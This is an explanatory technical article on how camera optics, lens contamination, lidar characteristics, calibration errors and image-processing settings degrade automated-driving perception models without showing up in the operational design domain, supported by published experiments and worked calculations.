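# How camera, lidar and image-processing changes degrade driving perception without appearing in the operating-domain description

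## What stands between the road and the data a driving model receives?

Automated vehicles locate other road users, lanes and obstacles with perception models, which are neural networks that take in sensor data and return a list of objects, each with a class, a position in metres, a size and often a speed. Engineers train these models on labelled recordings before installing them in vehicles. Night, snow and unfamiliar cities are well-known reasons for a trained model to do worse on the road than in testing, but changes inside the vehicle can also make it do worse. The data the network receives depends on glass, lenses, light-sensitive chips, lasers, processing software and a file of stored measurements, and any of these can change while the road stays the same.

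Caesar, Bankiti and colleagues (2019) recorded *nuScenes*, a public driving dataset, with two small Renaults that carried identical sets of six cameras, five radars and one lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. Each camera took twelve images a second at 1600 by 900 pixels, with automatic exposure and JPEG compression. Each second, the lidar turned twenty times and delivered up to 1.4 million points.

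### The camera

Light from the road often passes through a windscreen before it reaches the camera, and the glass bends it slightly and unevenly. *Windscreen Optical Quality for AI Algorithms* (2023) demonstrates theoretically and experimentally that the windscreen and camera lens form one optical system, whose quality cannot be determined by grading the two parts separately. Oblique astigmatism, a common fault of the glass, blurs the image along a particular direction. A model trained on images from a roof camera therefore receives a different kind of image when it runs behind a windscreen, and *Sensitivity analysis of AI-based algorithms for autonomous driving on optical wavefront aberrations* (2023) reports that this difference can significantly lower its performance.

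The lens focuses light on the image sensor, a chip with up to millions of light-sensitive elements. These elements register only brightness, so manufacturers cover them with a mosaic of colour filters. The usual mosaic, the Bayer pattern, repeats a block of one red, one blue and two green filters. *SoK* (Kühr, Hamad and colleagues, 2024), which follows the data from scene to software, notes that automotive cameras also use variants in which some filters are clear. Two cameras with the same resolution but different filters therefore produce different raw numbers for the same brake light.

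Each sensor element collects light for a short exposure time, which the frame rate limits to 33.3 milliseconds at 30 images a second and 16.6 at 60, according to *Computer vision in automated parking systems* (2021). A higher frame rate therefore leaves less light for each image after dark. Many chips read out their rows one after another (rolling shutter), so the top and bottom of an image are captured at slightly different moments. Automotive sensors often combine several exposures of the same scene so that one frame can show both a dark tunnel and its bright exit.

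The chip outputs a raw image that an ordinary viewer would not take for a photograph. An image signal processor (ISP), in hardware or software, then estimates the two missing colours at every pixel from neighbouring pixels, reduces the number of brightness levels, suppresses noise, adjusts colour and tone, rescales and crops, and frequently applies lossy compression. *Reconfiguring the Imaging Pipeline for Computer Vision* (2017) puts the number of stages in a modern ISP at up to several hundred, many of them trade secrets. The network receives the finished image as an array of numbers, and software also measures that image to set the exposure of the next one.

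### The lidar

A lidar supplies its own light. It fires a laser pulse a few nanoseconds long, waits for the echo and converts the waiting time τ into a range R, where c is the speed of light:

R = cτ / 2

An echo after 667 nanoseconds means an object 100 metres away, and a timing error of one nanosecond shifts it by 15 centimetres.

Whether an echo registers at all depends on its power. Guo (2025), in *Ranging Performance Analysis in Automotive DToF Lidars*, derives that power step by step, and for a matt surface larger than the laser spot the steps combine to

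P_r = η · P_t · A · ρ · cos φ · T² / (π R²)

Here the device determines the laser's peak power P_t, the area A of the receiving aperture and the efficiency η of the receiving optics. The scene determines the target's reflectivity ρ, the angle φ at which the receiver views it, its range R and the share T of light that survives one trip through the air. A circuit compares the signal with a threshold, which Guo sets at five times the background noise, most of it from sunlight, and an echo below the threshold produces no point in the data. Because received power falls with the square of range, losing a quarter of the laser's output shortens its reach by about 13 per cent in clear air.

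The device repeats this measurement in many directions. The nuScenes lidar has 32 beams, each at a different vertical angle, spread over 40 degrees. If the spacing is even, neighbouring beams are 1.1 metres apart at a range of 50 metres, so one or two of them hit an adult standing there. The lidar produces a point cloud, a list of positions in space, each with an intensity that records the strength of the echo. *Mapping and Localization Using LiDAR Fiducial Markers* (2025) explains that intensity varies with the material, texture and angle of the surface. By the equation above, it also varies with the condition of the device.

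### From pixels to metres

A pixel has a row and a column but no distance. To place an object on the road, software needs two sets of stored figures. Intrinsic calibration describes the inside of the camera: its focal length f in pixels, the point (c_u, c_v) where the optical axis meets the image, and the distortion of the lens. Extrinsic calibration gives the camera's position and direction on the vehicle, as a shift and a rotation. Once the extrinsic figures have converted a point into the camera's own coordinates, with X to the right, Y down and Z forward, the intrinsic ones (leaving distortion aside) give its place in the image:

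u = f · X/Z + c_u,  v = f · Y/Z + c_v

Every point along a ray of light lands on the same pixel, so working back from the image to the road takes one more fact. If the road is flat and the camera looks straight ahead from a height h, a tyre that touches the ground v′ pixels below the horizon is at a distance Z = f · h / v′, where f is the focal length in pixels. The nuScenes front camera spreads 1600 pixels over 70 degrees, which makes f about 1,140. At a camera height of 1.5 metres, a tyre 50 metres away appears 34 pixels below the horizon. If the camera then tilts by one degree and the stored figures stay the same, the tyre moves by 20 pixels and the formula returns either 32 metres or 120, depending on the direction of the tilt. Sideways errors are milder but still matter. Li, Gou and colleagues (2025) warn in *Improvement on LiDAR-Camera Calibration Using Square Targets* that one degree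 of rotation can displace a distant object by metres. A wrong focal length changes all distances in proportion.

Learned detectors do not apply the flat-road formula, but many of them depend on the same stored figures. As *Neural Rendering for Sensor Adaptation in 3D Object Detection* (Embacher, Holtz and colleagues, 2025) explains, the detector DETR3D proposes an object's 3D centre, projects that point into every camera image where it could be visible, and uses the image features there to revise its proposal. BEVFormer, also widely used, projects points from a bird's-eye grid in a similar way. If the figures are wrong, both detectors collect features from the wrong part of the image. Systems that combine lidar with cameras also depend on these figures, because they must rotate and shift each laser point into the camera's coordinates before projecting it onto the image (*Cal or No Cal?*,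 2025). *The RoboSense Challenge* (2026), a competition on robust perception, lists systematic bias in 3D positions among the effects of small extrinsic errors in these systems.

### One scene, many possible inputs

All of this fits into one line:

x = g(s, θ)

The scene s is everything outside the vehicle: road, traffic, light, weather. The state of the sensor θ covers the optics and whatever sits on them, the chip, the laser, the software version, the true position of each device and the stored figures for that position. The function g stands for the physics and the processing, including rules such as automatic exposure, and x is what the model receives. (Random noise makes g slightly different on each occasion, which changes nothing below.)

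Take a single pixel and suppose that, over all the scenes in some town, its brightness spreads evenly between 0 and 100. Stray light in the lens then adds 20 to every reading. The new readings run from 20 to 120. Nothing in the town has changed, so the distribution of s is what it was, and yet the distribution of x has moved. For any set B of possible inputs,

P_θ(x ∈ B) = P( s : g(s, θ) ∈ B )

and a new θ changes which scenes land in B. Software could repair the example by subtracting 20, provided it knew the amount. Had the pixel saturated at 110, though, all scenes with a true brightness from 90 to 100 would give the same reading, and no later processing of that pixel could tell them apart.

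A domain shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. It is a scene-side shift if the cause lies in s, such as a new city or nightfall, and a sensor-side shift if the cause lies in θ. Rain can cause both. Falling drops are part of the scene and dim distant objects for every vehicle on the road. A drop on the lens cover causes a sensor-side shift because it distorts one patch of one camera's image. The distortion stays in that patch while the car turns and may remain after the car has left the rain.

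*Data Shift of Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Xu, 2025) gives the standard statistical definitions of two kinds of shift. In covariate shift, the inputs x change but the relation P(y|x) between an input and its correct answer y stays the same, while in concept shift that relation changes. Sensor-side shifts can take either form. Mild stray light is close to covariate shift, because a washed-out car is still a car in the same place. An unnoticed camera tilt causes concept shift, which is worse because the same pixels now correspond to a different distance, so a model that reproduces its training perfectly will give the wrong answer.

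### The operational design domain

The operational design domain (ODD) of an automated driving system is the set of conditions, stated in advance by its developers, under which it may operate. The car industry usually uses the definition in J3016, a standard from the engineering society SAE, which mentions "environmental, geographical, and time-of-day restrictions" and the presence or absence of certain traffic or road features. The international standard for describing ODDs, ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023), arranges the conditions in a hierarchy. An ODD thus describes s and usually leaves out θ. The shift is hidden in the sense that a vehicle can stay within every stated limit while its sensor data drifts away from anything in the training set.

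*Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), by four engineers at the supplier Bosch, distinguishes the ODD distribution, which people describe in terms of weather, road features and traffic participants, from the sensor data distribution, which consists of pixels or laser points. A camera and a lidar on one car share an ODD distribution but have quite different sensor data distributions. The sensor data distribution depends on the world, so a change in the ODD distribution alters it too. It can also change while the ODD distribution stays the same, and the paper gives sensor ageing as an example. The paper also names differences in cameras, normalisation and post-processing as sources of mismatch between development data and operation. Its notation gives each sensor a fixed label k and makes the sensor's data conditional on the world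 alone. This is convenient for comparing a camera with a lidar, but an ageing camera keeps its label while its data changes, so the equation above includes θ as a separate variable.

### Measuring the loss

Claims about lost accuracy are mostly based on a few scores. Recall is the share of real objects that a detector finds, and precision is the share of its detections that correspond to real objects. A detector gives each detection a confidence score, and accepting detections with lower scores raises recall but usually lowers precision. Average precision summarizes this trade-off for one class of object as the area under the curve of precision against recall. Mean average precision (mAP) is the average over classes, given here on a scale from 0 to 100.

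Everything then turns on what counts as finding an object. In nuScenes, the centre of the predicted box must lie within a set distance of the true centre on the ground, and Caesar and colleagues average over four such distances: 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Imagine a detector that finds every object, raises no false alarms and puts each box 1.5 metres off. It fails completely at the two strict distances, passes at the two loose ones and scores an mAP of 50. So mAP mixes missed objects with misplaced ones. The nuScenes detection score (NDS) separates them somewhat:

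NDS = (1/10) · [ 5 · mAP + Σ (1 − min(1, e)) ]

with mAP here between 0 and 1, and the sum running over five average errors e of the matched boxes, in position, size, orientation, speed and attributes (whether a pedestrian is sitting or standing, for instance). In the original benchmark a lidar detector and a camera detector had almost the same mAP, 30.5 and 30.4. Their NDS came to 45.3 and 38.4, because the camera detector placed objects less exactly and judged speeds badly.

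The scores also depend partly on the equipment. The nuScenes protocol ignores labelled objects that returned no lidar or radar signal, a rule that *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) restates, so the sensors on the recording car affect which objects are scored.

When a model is trained on one public dataset and tested on another with different cameras, any sensor-side loss is mixed with the effects of different streets, different traffic and often different labelling rules. Embacher and colleagues consider this mixture unavoidable in existing cross-dataset studies, and *Understanding Cross-Rig Generalization in Automotive Perception* (Bader, Eberhardt and colleagues, 2026) makes the same criticism. Both groups instead used CARLA, a driving simulator. Embacher and colleagues recorded each scene simultaneously from the camera positions of an SUV and of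 a subcompact, 50 centimetres lower. Bader and colleagues replayed identical traffic under 14 sensor rigs, a rig being the full set of sensors on a vehicle with their mounting positions. This design isolates the effect of geometry but leaves out the optical and electronic peculiarities of real cameras, which Bader and colleagues deliberately did not model.

The effect of a sensor change is rarely easy to isolate on real vehicles, though a careful intervention can help. In *Beyond the Benchmark*, Zhu, Qu and colleagues (2026) ran a published multi-camera detector on a new five-camera vehicle in a new city. Its mAP for vehicles was 4.1, even with the correct calibration. That low score could reflect the new cameras, the new city, or both. The group then corrected only for known differences between the old and new rigs, such as camera height and frame rate, without changing the network's weights.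 The score rose to 42.0 on the same rig, so the change of sensors must account for a large part of the original failure.

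## What do lens flare, dirt and water drops do to detection?

Flare, dirt and water on the lens count as sensor-side shifts, even when they come from the sun or a muddy road, because a second camera a few centimetres away can have a clear view of the same scene.

### Flare

Lens flare is light from a bright source, such as a distant lamp, that lands outside the small spot on the sensor where it should be focused. Every glass surface in the lens reflects some of the light that reaches it, and light that is reflected twice heads towards the sensor again but lands in the wrong place. Where this light is still roughly in focus, it forms ghosts, which are coloured spots along a line through the image. Scratches and smears draw the light into streaks. The rest of the stray light spreads over the whole frame as veiling glare.

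Alam, Kaleem and Kelouwani (2024), in *How to deal with glare for improved perception of Autonomous Vehicles*, describe the spread with a function of the distance r, in pixels, from the place where the light should have landed:

g(r) = p₁ δ(r) + p₂ exp(−p₃ r^p₄)

The first term represents light that reaches the correct pixel (δ is zero everywhere except at r = 0), and the second is a halo that fades with distance. The parameters p₁ to p₄ depend on the lens and the camera body. Each pixel receives its own light plus a share from every other pixel, weighted by g. The halo has to extend over twice the size of the image because a lamp in one corner can brighten the opposite corner. The function is the same in all directions, so it covers veiling glare but not ghosts or streaks. According to Alam and colleagues, glare affects vehicle cameras more than good photographic ones because manufacturers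 choose simple lenses without anti-glare coatings to reduce cost and size.

Suppose a dark car has a luminance of 20 units and the road behind it 30. The contrast is (30 − 20)/30, or 0.33. Veiling glare that adds 60 units to both reduces the contrast to (90 − 80)/90, or 0.11. Subtracting the 60 units would restore the contrast, but it would not remove the random noise in the light, which grows with the square root of brightness. The noise on the road surface is now about 1.7 times as large, while the difference between car and road is still 10 units.

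In an early test on real images, *GLARE* (Gray, Moraes and colleagues, 2022) collected 2,157 dashcam images of American traffic signs in strong sunlight and trained seven detectors. A sign counted as found if the overlap between the predicted and true boxes was at least half of the total area they covered. Detectors trained on LISA, an older sign dataset without strong glare, reached an average mAP of 34.7 on the glare images. Training on glare images instead raised it to 59.2, and training on both sets raised it to 67.9.

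The test has no glare-free images of the same signs, so the 24.5-point gap doesn't measure how much glare degrades detection. The LISA images also came from different cameras and roads, and some test frames came from the same videos as training frames. *What Demands Attention in Urban Street Scenes* (2025), a survey of driving datasets, adds that GLARE labels only one sign per image even when several are visible, and that most of the glare is in the sky, away from the signs. The gap also varied widely between detectors. YOLOX scored 51.5 when trained on glare and 17.0 when trained without it, while TOOD dropped only from 63.5 to 57.4.

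Ceccarelli and Secci (2020) made a cleaner comparison, though with artificial flare, in *RGB cameras failures and their effects in autonomous driving applications*. They drew flares at random positions and angles onto images from KITTI, a driving dataset recorded in Karlsruhe, and ran six car detectors on the originals and the altered copies. Average precision fell from 87 to 60 for the least affected of the four single-camera detectors, and from 89 to 57 for the most affected. The two stereo detectors lost at most 13 points, but only one camera of the pair had the flare.

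Newer research examines flare at night. After sixteen crashes, investigated by US regulators, in which Teslas hit parked emergency vehicles, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025), in *PaniCar*, mounted flashing emergency lights on ordinary cars and filmed them with the cameras of seven driver-assistance products. They then ran four widely used detectors on the footage. In footage from a Tesla's front camera, the detectors' confidence scores for the car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off but fluctuated with them on, at times falling below 0.4. In one frame, the detector SSD gave the car a score of 0.03.

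In another recording, with a blue light and a different camera, the confidence rose and fell about 1.3 times a second, the same rate at which a light meter registered the flashes. With a red and blue set of lights, the detector Faster R-CNN scored the car below 0.4 in a fifth of the frames, while a blue set barely affected it. Tracking software, which links detections from one frame to the next, did not fill the gaps. The effect occurred mainly in the dark, where the lowest confidence Faster R-CNN gave a car with flashing lights was 0.59, compared with 0.95 in bright daylight.

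Feldman and colleagues had no access to the detectors that Tesla and the others install, so the result does not explain the crashes. Flashing lamps also cast coloured light onto the car carrying them, and the experiment does not separate this change in the scene from stray light in the lens.

Ordinary streetlights also cause flare. *Learning to Remove Lens Flare in Event Camera* (2025) selects sequences from DSEC, a common driving dataset, in which a burst of flare occurs each time the vehicle passes under a streetlight. (Event cameras register changes in brightness instead of whole frames.) *FlareX* (2025) gives examples in which flare causes a detector to miss bicycles and motorcycles or mistake a bicycle for a motorcycle. These are selected examples, so they don't show how often such errors occur.

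### Dirt and drops

A speck of dirt on a lens is far too close to be in focus, so it appears as a soft, slightly darker patch instead of a distinct grain. Light from a distant point enters the lens as a bundle of rays as wide as the aperture, and the speck blocks only the rays that hit it. A lens with a focal length of 4.5 millimetres at F/1.4 has an aperture of 3.2 millimetres, so a one-millimetre grain blocks about a tenth of the bundle. A clump of mud wider than the aperture blocks some directions completely, but its border in the image is still soft and partly transparent.

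A water drop lets most of the light through and sends it to the wrong place. In their model of a drop, Porav, Bruls and Newman (2019), in *I Can See Clearly Now*, treat it as a simple lens. The pixel at position (u, v) then displays a different point of the scene:

x = u + R · B,  y = v + G · B

B is the thickness of the water at that spot, and R and G give the sideways and vertical bending. This bending can make a patch of sky appear where a pedestrian is standing. The drop also blurs the view. In *Learning From Synthetic Photorealistic Raindrop for Single Image Raindrop Removal*, Hao, You and colleagues (2026) doubt that any explicit formula can cover all the factors that determine how a drop looks.

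The effect of a water drop on the image depends on the distance between the glass and the lens. Suppose a drop five millimetres wide sits on a windscreen five centimetres in front of a 3.2-millimetre aperture, and the camera has the focal length of the nuScenes front camera, about 1,140 pixels. The drop intercepts all the light for a core 41 pixels wide, which is the width of a car 50 metres away. It intercepts part of the light around that core, out to a total width of 187 pixels. Closer to the lens, the same drop would affect a larger part of the view, but less sharply.

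The worst drops in front of a camera behind the windscreen last only until the next wiper stroke, but surround-view cameras have no wiper. A car usually has four of these cameras, with fisheye lenses that cover the area up to about ten metres away for parking and slow traffic. Uřičář, Sistu and colleagues (2019) explain in *Let's Get Dirty* that the lenses are directly exposed, that tyres splash them with mud and water, and that wind deposits dust on them. Mud dries and stays on the lens. Das (2019) describes in *SoildNet* how some cars can rinse the lens with warm water from a separate tank, but only after software has recognised the dirt.

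In the KITTI experiment, Ceccarelli and Secci laid 36 different pictures of dirt over the images, and the four single-camera detectors lost less than three points of accuracy on average and about 12 at worst. Uřičář and colleagues found a much larger loss in semantic segmentation, the task of assigning every pixel to a class such as road or car. The usual score for this task is the mean intersection over union (mIoU), which divides the area that prediction and truth share by the area they cover together for each class, then averages the results over the classes. On 10,000 fisheye images with artificial dirt, the mIoU of a model trained on clean images fell from 56.6 to 34.8.

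The tasks account for some of the difference. A detector can recognise a car from the half that is still visible, but segmentation scores also count the pixels behind the dirt, where the model's predictions are only guesses.

Kumar, Brophy and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Impact of Weather-Induced Sensor Occlusion on BEVFusion*, tested a more recent 3D detector that combines cameras and lidar. They used the outlines of real soiling in fisheye images to blur the corresponding areas of nuScenes images, and left the model unchanged. With cameras alone, mAP dropped from 35.6 to 20.9. With cameras and lidar, it dropped from 68.5 to 65.7. Lidar alone scored 64.7, so soiling cut the cameras' contribution from 3.8 points to 1.0.

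In *A Cost-Effective and Climate-Resilient Air Pressure System for Rain Effect Reduction*, Sabry, Gorospe and Olaverri-Monreal (2026) filmed a pedestrian in dry weather and in real rain, using an exposed camera on a research vehicle. The detector found the pedestrian in every dry frame but in only 8.3 per cent of frames in rain. Blowing air across the lens, with equipment that cost less than 100 euros, raised the rain figure to 41.6 per cent. The air cleared the lens but did not change the falling rain or dark clouds, so water on the glass probably accounts for at least a third of the frames lost. The test was small, with 100 seconds of video per condition, and it used YOLOv4-tiny, an old detector built for speed more than accuracy, so a current detector should not be expected to give the same percentages.

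### Misses, false detections and the position of the patch

An mAP score does not distinguish between a soiled camera making a model miss things and making it detect things that aren't there. The clearest evidence on this comes from a 2019 experiment by Porav and colleagues. They mounted two cameras 29 millimetres apart behind a clear plastic chamber, sprayed water into the half in front of one lens and kept the other half dry. Driving around Oxford, they recorded about 50,000 pairs of images, one wet and one dry, with drops one to eight millimetres across. The task was to find road-marking pixels, and the group labelled 500 test images.

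The model missed far more marking pixels through the wet lens than through the dry one, but produced only slightly more false ones. Recall fell from 91.8 to 62.8 per cent, so misses rose from about 8 to 37 per 100 real marking pixels. False marking pixels rose from roughly 55 to 60 per 100 real ones. Precision fell from 62.7 to 51.2 per cent, mostly because the model made fewer correct detections.

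With real objects, flare and rain seem to follow the same pattern. Cars went undetected in *PaniCar* and a pedestrian went undetected in the air-stream test, although neither experiment included a count of false detections. If flare causes a detector to label a bicycle as a motorcycle, the error counts as both a missed bicycle and a false motorcycle.

The loss depends strongly on how much of the image is covered. With five pictures of raindrops, the average precision of one KITTI detector ranged from 21 to 87, which is almost its clean score. Ceccarelli and Secci attribute such differences to the number and size of the drops. Ice and condensation also did more harm when they covered more of the image. An average over soiling patterns therefore poorly predicts the loss from a particular dirty lens.

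None of these experiments moved a patch step by step across the image, so the effect of its position has to be worked out from geometry. At a camera height of 1.5 metres, the tyres of every vehicle more than 50 metres away touch the road within 34 pixels below the horizon. A drop with a 41-pixel core can hide the full height of that strip in one direction. If the same drop covers only sky, the only important things it can hide are traffic lights and overhead signs.

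The effect of a lens fault also depends on the vehicle's manoeuvre. Ceccarelli and Secci let a camera-only driving model steer with altered images in the CARLA simulator. Under moderate faults, including dirt, ice or rain on the lens, most collisions happened in turns, while the model could generally still avoid a vehicle directly ahead. Enough of the image was intact to recognise a large object in the middle, but not to plan a path through a curve.

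### Do artificial drops resemble real ones?

Many of these losses were measured on images with the effects added by software, and there is reason to doubt that the software reproduces the optics correctly. The KITTI experiment used semi-transparent pictures of drops, which cover the scene but do not bend its light. The masks of Kumar and colleagues only blur the image. *Occluded nuScenes* (2025), a dataset of artificially impaired driving images, imitates a wet lens by smearing the image in a random direction and adding droplets. Flare drawn onto a finished photograph is added after the ISP has adjusted the tones, whereas real stray light mixes with the scene's light before that step. Alam and colleagues insist that a model of glare must work on the light values from before the adjustment.

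Artificial dirt can look real to people and still be a poor substitute for real dirt in training. Laypeople could not tell the artificial dirt of Uřičář and colleagues from real dirt. But a network trained to locate dirt scored 47.4 on real soiled images after training on generated examples alone, compared with 74.0 after training on real ones. Adding the generated examples to the real ones raised the score to 91.7.

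The Oxford recordings allow a more direct check, because Porav and colleagues also added computer-generated drops to the images from the dry lens. Recall was close, at 59.5 per cent against 62.8 with real water. But precision fell to 36.4 per cent, or about 104 false marking pixels for every 100 real ones, compared with 60 behind real drops. The artificial drops were too harsh, particularly in making the model detect markings that weren't there. Real drops still did serious damage, so the objection is more about the size and kind of loss than whether there is one.

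### What restoration and training recover

Software can clean the image before the model receives it, or engineers can train the model on degraded images. The table shows segmentation results for both methods, measured by intersection over union (for road markings, the score covers a single class). Cityscapes is a public dataset of street scenes taken from a car.

| Experiment | Clean image | Spoiled image | After restoration | After training on spoiled images |
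|---|---|---|---|---|
| Porav and colleagues, real drops, road markings | 59.4 | 39.6 | 54.4 | 43.4 |
| The same scenes with artificial drops | 59.4 | 28.7 | 56.9 | 54.1 |
| Porav and colleagues, artificial drops, Cityscapes | 69.2 | 40.5 | 65.1 | 61.1 |
| Uřičář and colleagues, artificial dirt, fisheye images | 56.6 | 34.8 | not tested | 48.2 |
| Uřičář and colleagues, artificial dirt, Cityscapes | 38.1 | 26.6 | not tested | 38.0 |

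Restoration recovered about three quarters of the loss from real drops. Training with rainy images recovered only a fifth, although it had appeared to recover more than four fifths with artificial drops on the same scenes. Tests with artificial drops alone therefore overstate the benefit of this training. With real drops, the training recovered many of the missed markings, bringing recall to 80.7 per cent, but it also increased the number of false ones by about 40 per cent. The fisheye model trained on dirty images also did worse on clean ones, scoring 52.1, which was 4.5 points less than the model trained without dirty images.

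The restoration result also needs some caution. The cleaning network was trained on images from the same chamber and cameras as the test images, and it processed about one large image a second on the graphics card of the time. It also fills in the area behind a drop with plausible content, such as a stretch of road, which is usually right but dangerous if the drop covers a child.

Flare removal has done worse on real footage. Feldman and colleagues applied four published methods to videos of emergency vehicles at night. Faster R-CNN's average confidence in detecting the vehicles fell from 0.63 without flare removal to between 0.44 and 0.59 with it, depending on the method. YOLOv3's average rose from 0.50 to 0.51 with the best method and fell to 0.30 with the worst. Developers usually measure how closely the cleaned image resembles a flare-free one, but a better score evidently need not improve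 detection. *LightsOut* (2025), which first extends the image beyond its edges to reconstruct lamps just outside the frame, shows better detections with the recent detector YOLOv11, again in selected examples. It fails when the whole image is bright or the flare fills much of it.

Training on artificial emergency lights raised average confidence from 0.63 to 0.80 for Faster R-CNN and from 0.50 to 0.54 for YOLOv3, but lowered it from 0.49 to 0.40 for SSD. Adding a purpose-built flare remover in front of the retrained detectors brought the averages to 0.81, 0.71 and 0.56, respectively. These figures would also rise if a detector became more confident about everything, and the tests did not count false alarms.

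Every method that calculates stray light and subtracts it needs the true brightness of the lamp, but a headlight at night usually saturates the sensor, meaning it exceeds the highest value the sensor can record. Alam and colleagues estimate the missing brightness with a technique from haze removal before they subtract the halo. This works only for lamps inside the frame. For the sun just outside it, they recommend a lens hood.

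## What happens when a camera reads out or processes the same scene differently?

With a clean lens and an unchanged road, a camera still delivers a different image if its processing or the timing of its readout changes. The camera's part of the function x = g(s, θ) has two stages:

x = p(r(s))

The sensor turns the scene s into a raw image r(s), and the image signal processor p turns that into the image x that the model receives. A new chip changes r, while a new setting or software version changes p.

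### What each processing step does

Manufacturers arrange the steps in different orders and add some of their own, but most ISPs begin with the black level. An image sensor returns a small positive number even in complete darkness, and the ISP subtracts it. If a changed setting makes the ISP subtract too little, the leftover offset lowers contrast as veiling glare does. If the ISP subtracts too much, dark surfaces permanently lose their texture. With a black level of 60, for example, a dark coat that reads 80 turns black when the ISP subtracts 85. An error in the black level also tints the shadows, because a later step multiplies each colour, including its error, by a different factor.

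Oala, Aversa and colleagues (2022), in *Data Models for Dataset Drift Controls in Machine Learning With Optical Images*, searched for the ISP settings that would most mislead a classifier of white blood cells. Changes to the black level and to noise reduction did the most damage. At one point in the search, changing the blur setting altered the images almost twice as much as changing the black level, but the drop in accuracy was about a third smaller.

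Simple demosaicing fills in each pixel's missing colours by averaging neighbouring pixels. This softens edges and can leave staircase patterns along them and false colours in fine stripes. Better methods follow the edges but take more computation. Noise reduction also averages neighbouring pixels, usually with a rule that spares strong edges. A stronger setting gives cleaner surfaces but removes texture and faint outlines, such as the outline of a grey coat against a grey wall.

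White balance multiplies the red, green and blue values by separate factors so that a grey object looks grey under any lamp. *Overview and Empirical Analysis of ISP Parameter Tuning for Visual Perception* (Yahiaoui, Horgan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of orange sodium streetlights. People expect a street under these lamps to look orange, but the tint makes it hard to tell a yellow lane marking from a white one. Colour correction then mixes the three channels to undo the leakage of light between neighbouring pixels, and a strong correction adds colour noise. White balance can cause a much larger error than colour correction. *RAWild* (Liu, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports that white balance factors can differ threefold or more between sensors and lamps, while the mixing terms are at most 10 to 20 per cent of the main channel.

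Tone mapping redistributes brightness. Its simplest form, gamma correction, raises each brightness value, scaled from 0 to 1, to a power of about 0.45. The difference between 0.01 and 0.02 in deep shadow grows to 0.046, while the difference between 0.80 and 0.81 shrinks to 0.005. With a power of 1, both differences would stay at 0.01, so a pedestrian in the shadows would have much less contrast than with gamma correction, and a brightly lit sign would have somewhat more. Local tone mapping adjusts each region of the image separately, which brings out detail but can also amplify noise and create bright or dark fringes along edges.

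Sharpening exaggerates the difference between a pixel and a blurred copy of its surroundings. At an edge between surfaces of brightness 100 and 200, the blurred copy might be 140 on the dark side and 160 on the bright side. Adding half the difference to each pixel changes the two sides to 80 and 220. This strengthens the edge but adds a dark fringe and a bright one, which edge-detection software may detect as extra edges. Lossy compression, the last step, discards fine detail that people hardly notice. Heavy compression smears texture and, in JPEG images, leaves visible borders between blocks of eight by eight pixels. Yahiaoui and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which several neural networks performed well with JPEG compression and changes in contrast but worse with blur and noise.

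### Why the settings change

Surround-view cameras were first used to show drivers the area around the car. Yahiaoui and colleagues at the supplier Valeo explain that these systems typically use one ISP for both the driver's display and the detection software, and that engineers tune it mainly for viewers. Adjusting the picture after the detection software is finished also changes the software's input. The group expects this to harm detection because nobody measures detection accuracy during the adjustment. Many newer chips have room for two ISPs, one for each purpose, but both use the same sensor and therefore the same exposure time.

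Changing supplier also changes the image signal processor (ISP). *Hardware-in-the-loop End-to-end Optimization* describes ISPs as proprietary black boxes with tens to hundreds of settings, which experts adjust by hand using visual inspection and image-quality scores. Molloy, Deegan and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of ISP Tuning on Object Detection*, consider it highly unlikely that any two ISPs have the same configuration. The image can also change when the ISP stays the same. Robidoux (2021), in *End to End High Dynamic Range Camera Pipeline Optimization*, points out that the best settings depend on the lens and the sensor. A manufacturer that replaces either has reason to retune the ISP.

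A firmware update can change the camera's image-processing settings without any change to the hardware, and its effect may depend on the light. *Automatic ISP image quality tuning using non-linear optimization* (2019) explains that cameras store separate settings for several levels of gain, the electronic amplification that brightens dim images, and interpolate between them while running. An update to the high-gain settings alone would change images taken at night but not those taken in daylight, so a check on a sunny test track would miss it. These are reasons to expect such shifts, but none of these papers traces a failure on the road to a particular update or change of supplier.

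### An ISP can also hide a change of sensor

In *ISP4ML* (2019), Hansen, Vilkin and colleagues measured how a change of sensor affects small image classifiers called MobileNets. They had no large labelled set of raw images, so they simulated each sensor's raw output by approximately reversing the processing of ordinary ImageNet photographs. When a MobileNet trained on simulated raw images from one sensor was tested on those from another, its accuracy fell from 53.9 to 31.7 per cent. That is a loss of 22.2 percentage points, although the paper's text reports 21.8. When an image signal processor (ISP) tuned to each sensor processed the images first, the loss was only 4.3 points.

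This follows from the equation at the start of this section. If a second sensor produces different raw values r′(s), engineers can choose a second ISP p′ so that p′(r′(s)) is close to p(r(s)), and the model receives nearly the same image as before. An ISP can therefore hide a difference between sensors, and it can also change the image when the sensor has not changed. It hides the difference only if engineers have tuned it to the new sensor, and it cannot recover detail that the new sensor did not record.

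The size of the benefit is uncertain because both sensors in this comparison were software models. Hansen and colleagues checked their simulation against 4,000 real raw images of 50 objects, and the ISP helped there too. But those images came from only one of the two sensors, and even the best classifier recognised 15 per cent of them.

### How much detection suffers

Yahiaoui and colleagues applied sharpening and contrast filters to 20 videos from fisheye cameras on a car, then ran a pedestrian detector on the results. Without filters, the detector found 74.4 per cent of the pedestrians. One strong sharpening filter raised this to 88.8 per cent, although the images looked noisy and had obvious fringes. A gentler method produced more attractive images but lowered the rate to between 71.2 and 72.8 per cent.

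The detection rate ranged from 64.5 to 84.4 per cent depending on the contrast filter. But the filter with the lowest rate also cut false detections from 0.10 to 0.02 per frame, so part of its effect resembles that of a stricter confidence threshold more than a loss of information. The detector was also simple, with a range of about eight metres, and the camera's ISP had already processed the videos.

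Molloy and colleagues avoided that last weakness by starting from raw images. They photographed cars, cyclists and pedestrians moving along set paths in a car park, labelled 8,156 objects in 580 images, and varied eight ISP settings one at a time. They then ran 14 detectors on every version. Accuracy fell gradually as a setting moved away from its default, with no sudden drop close to the default. Contrast, sharpening and noise reduction reduced accuracy most at extreme settings, while the choice of demosaicing method had the least effect.

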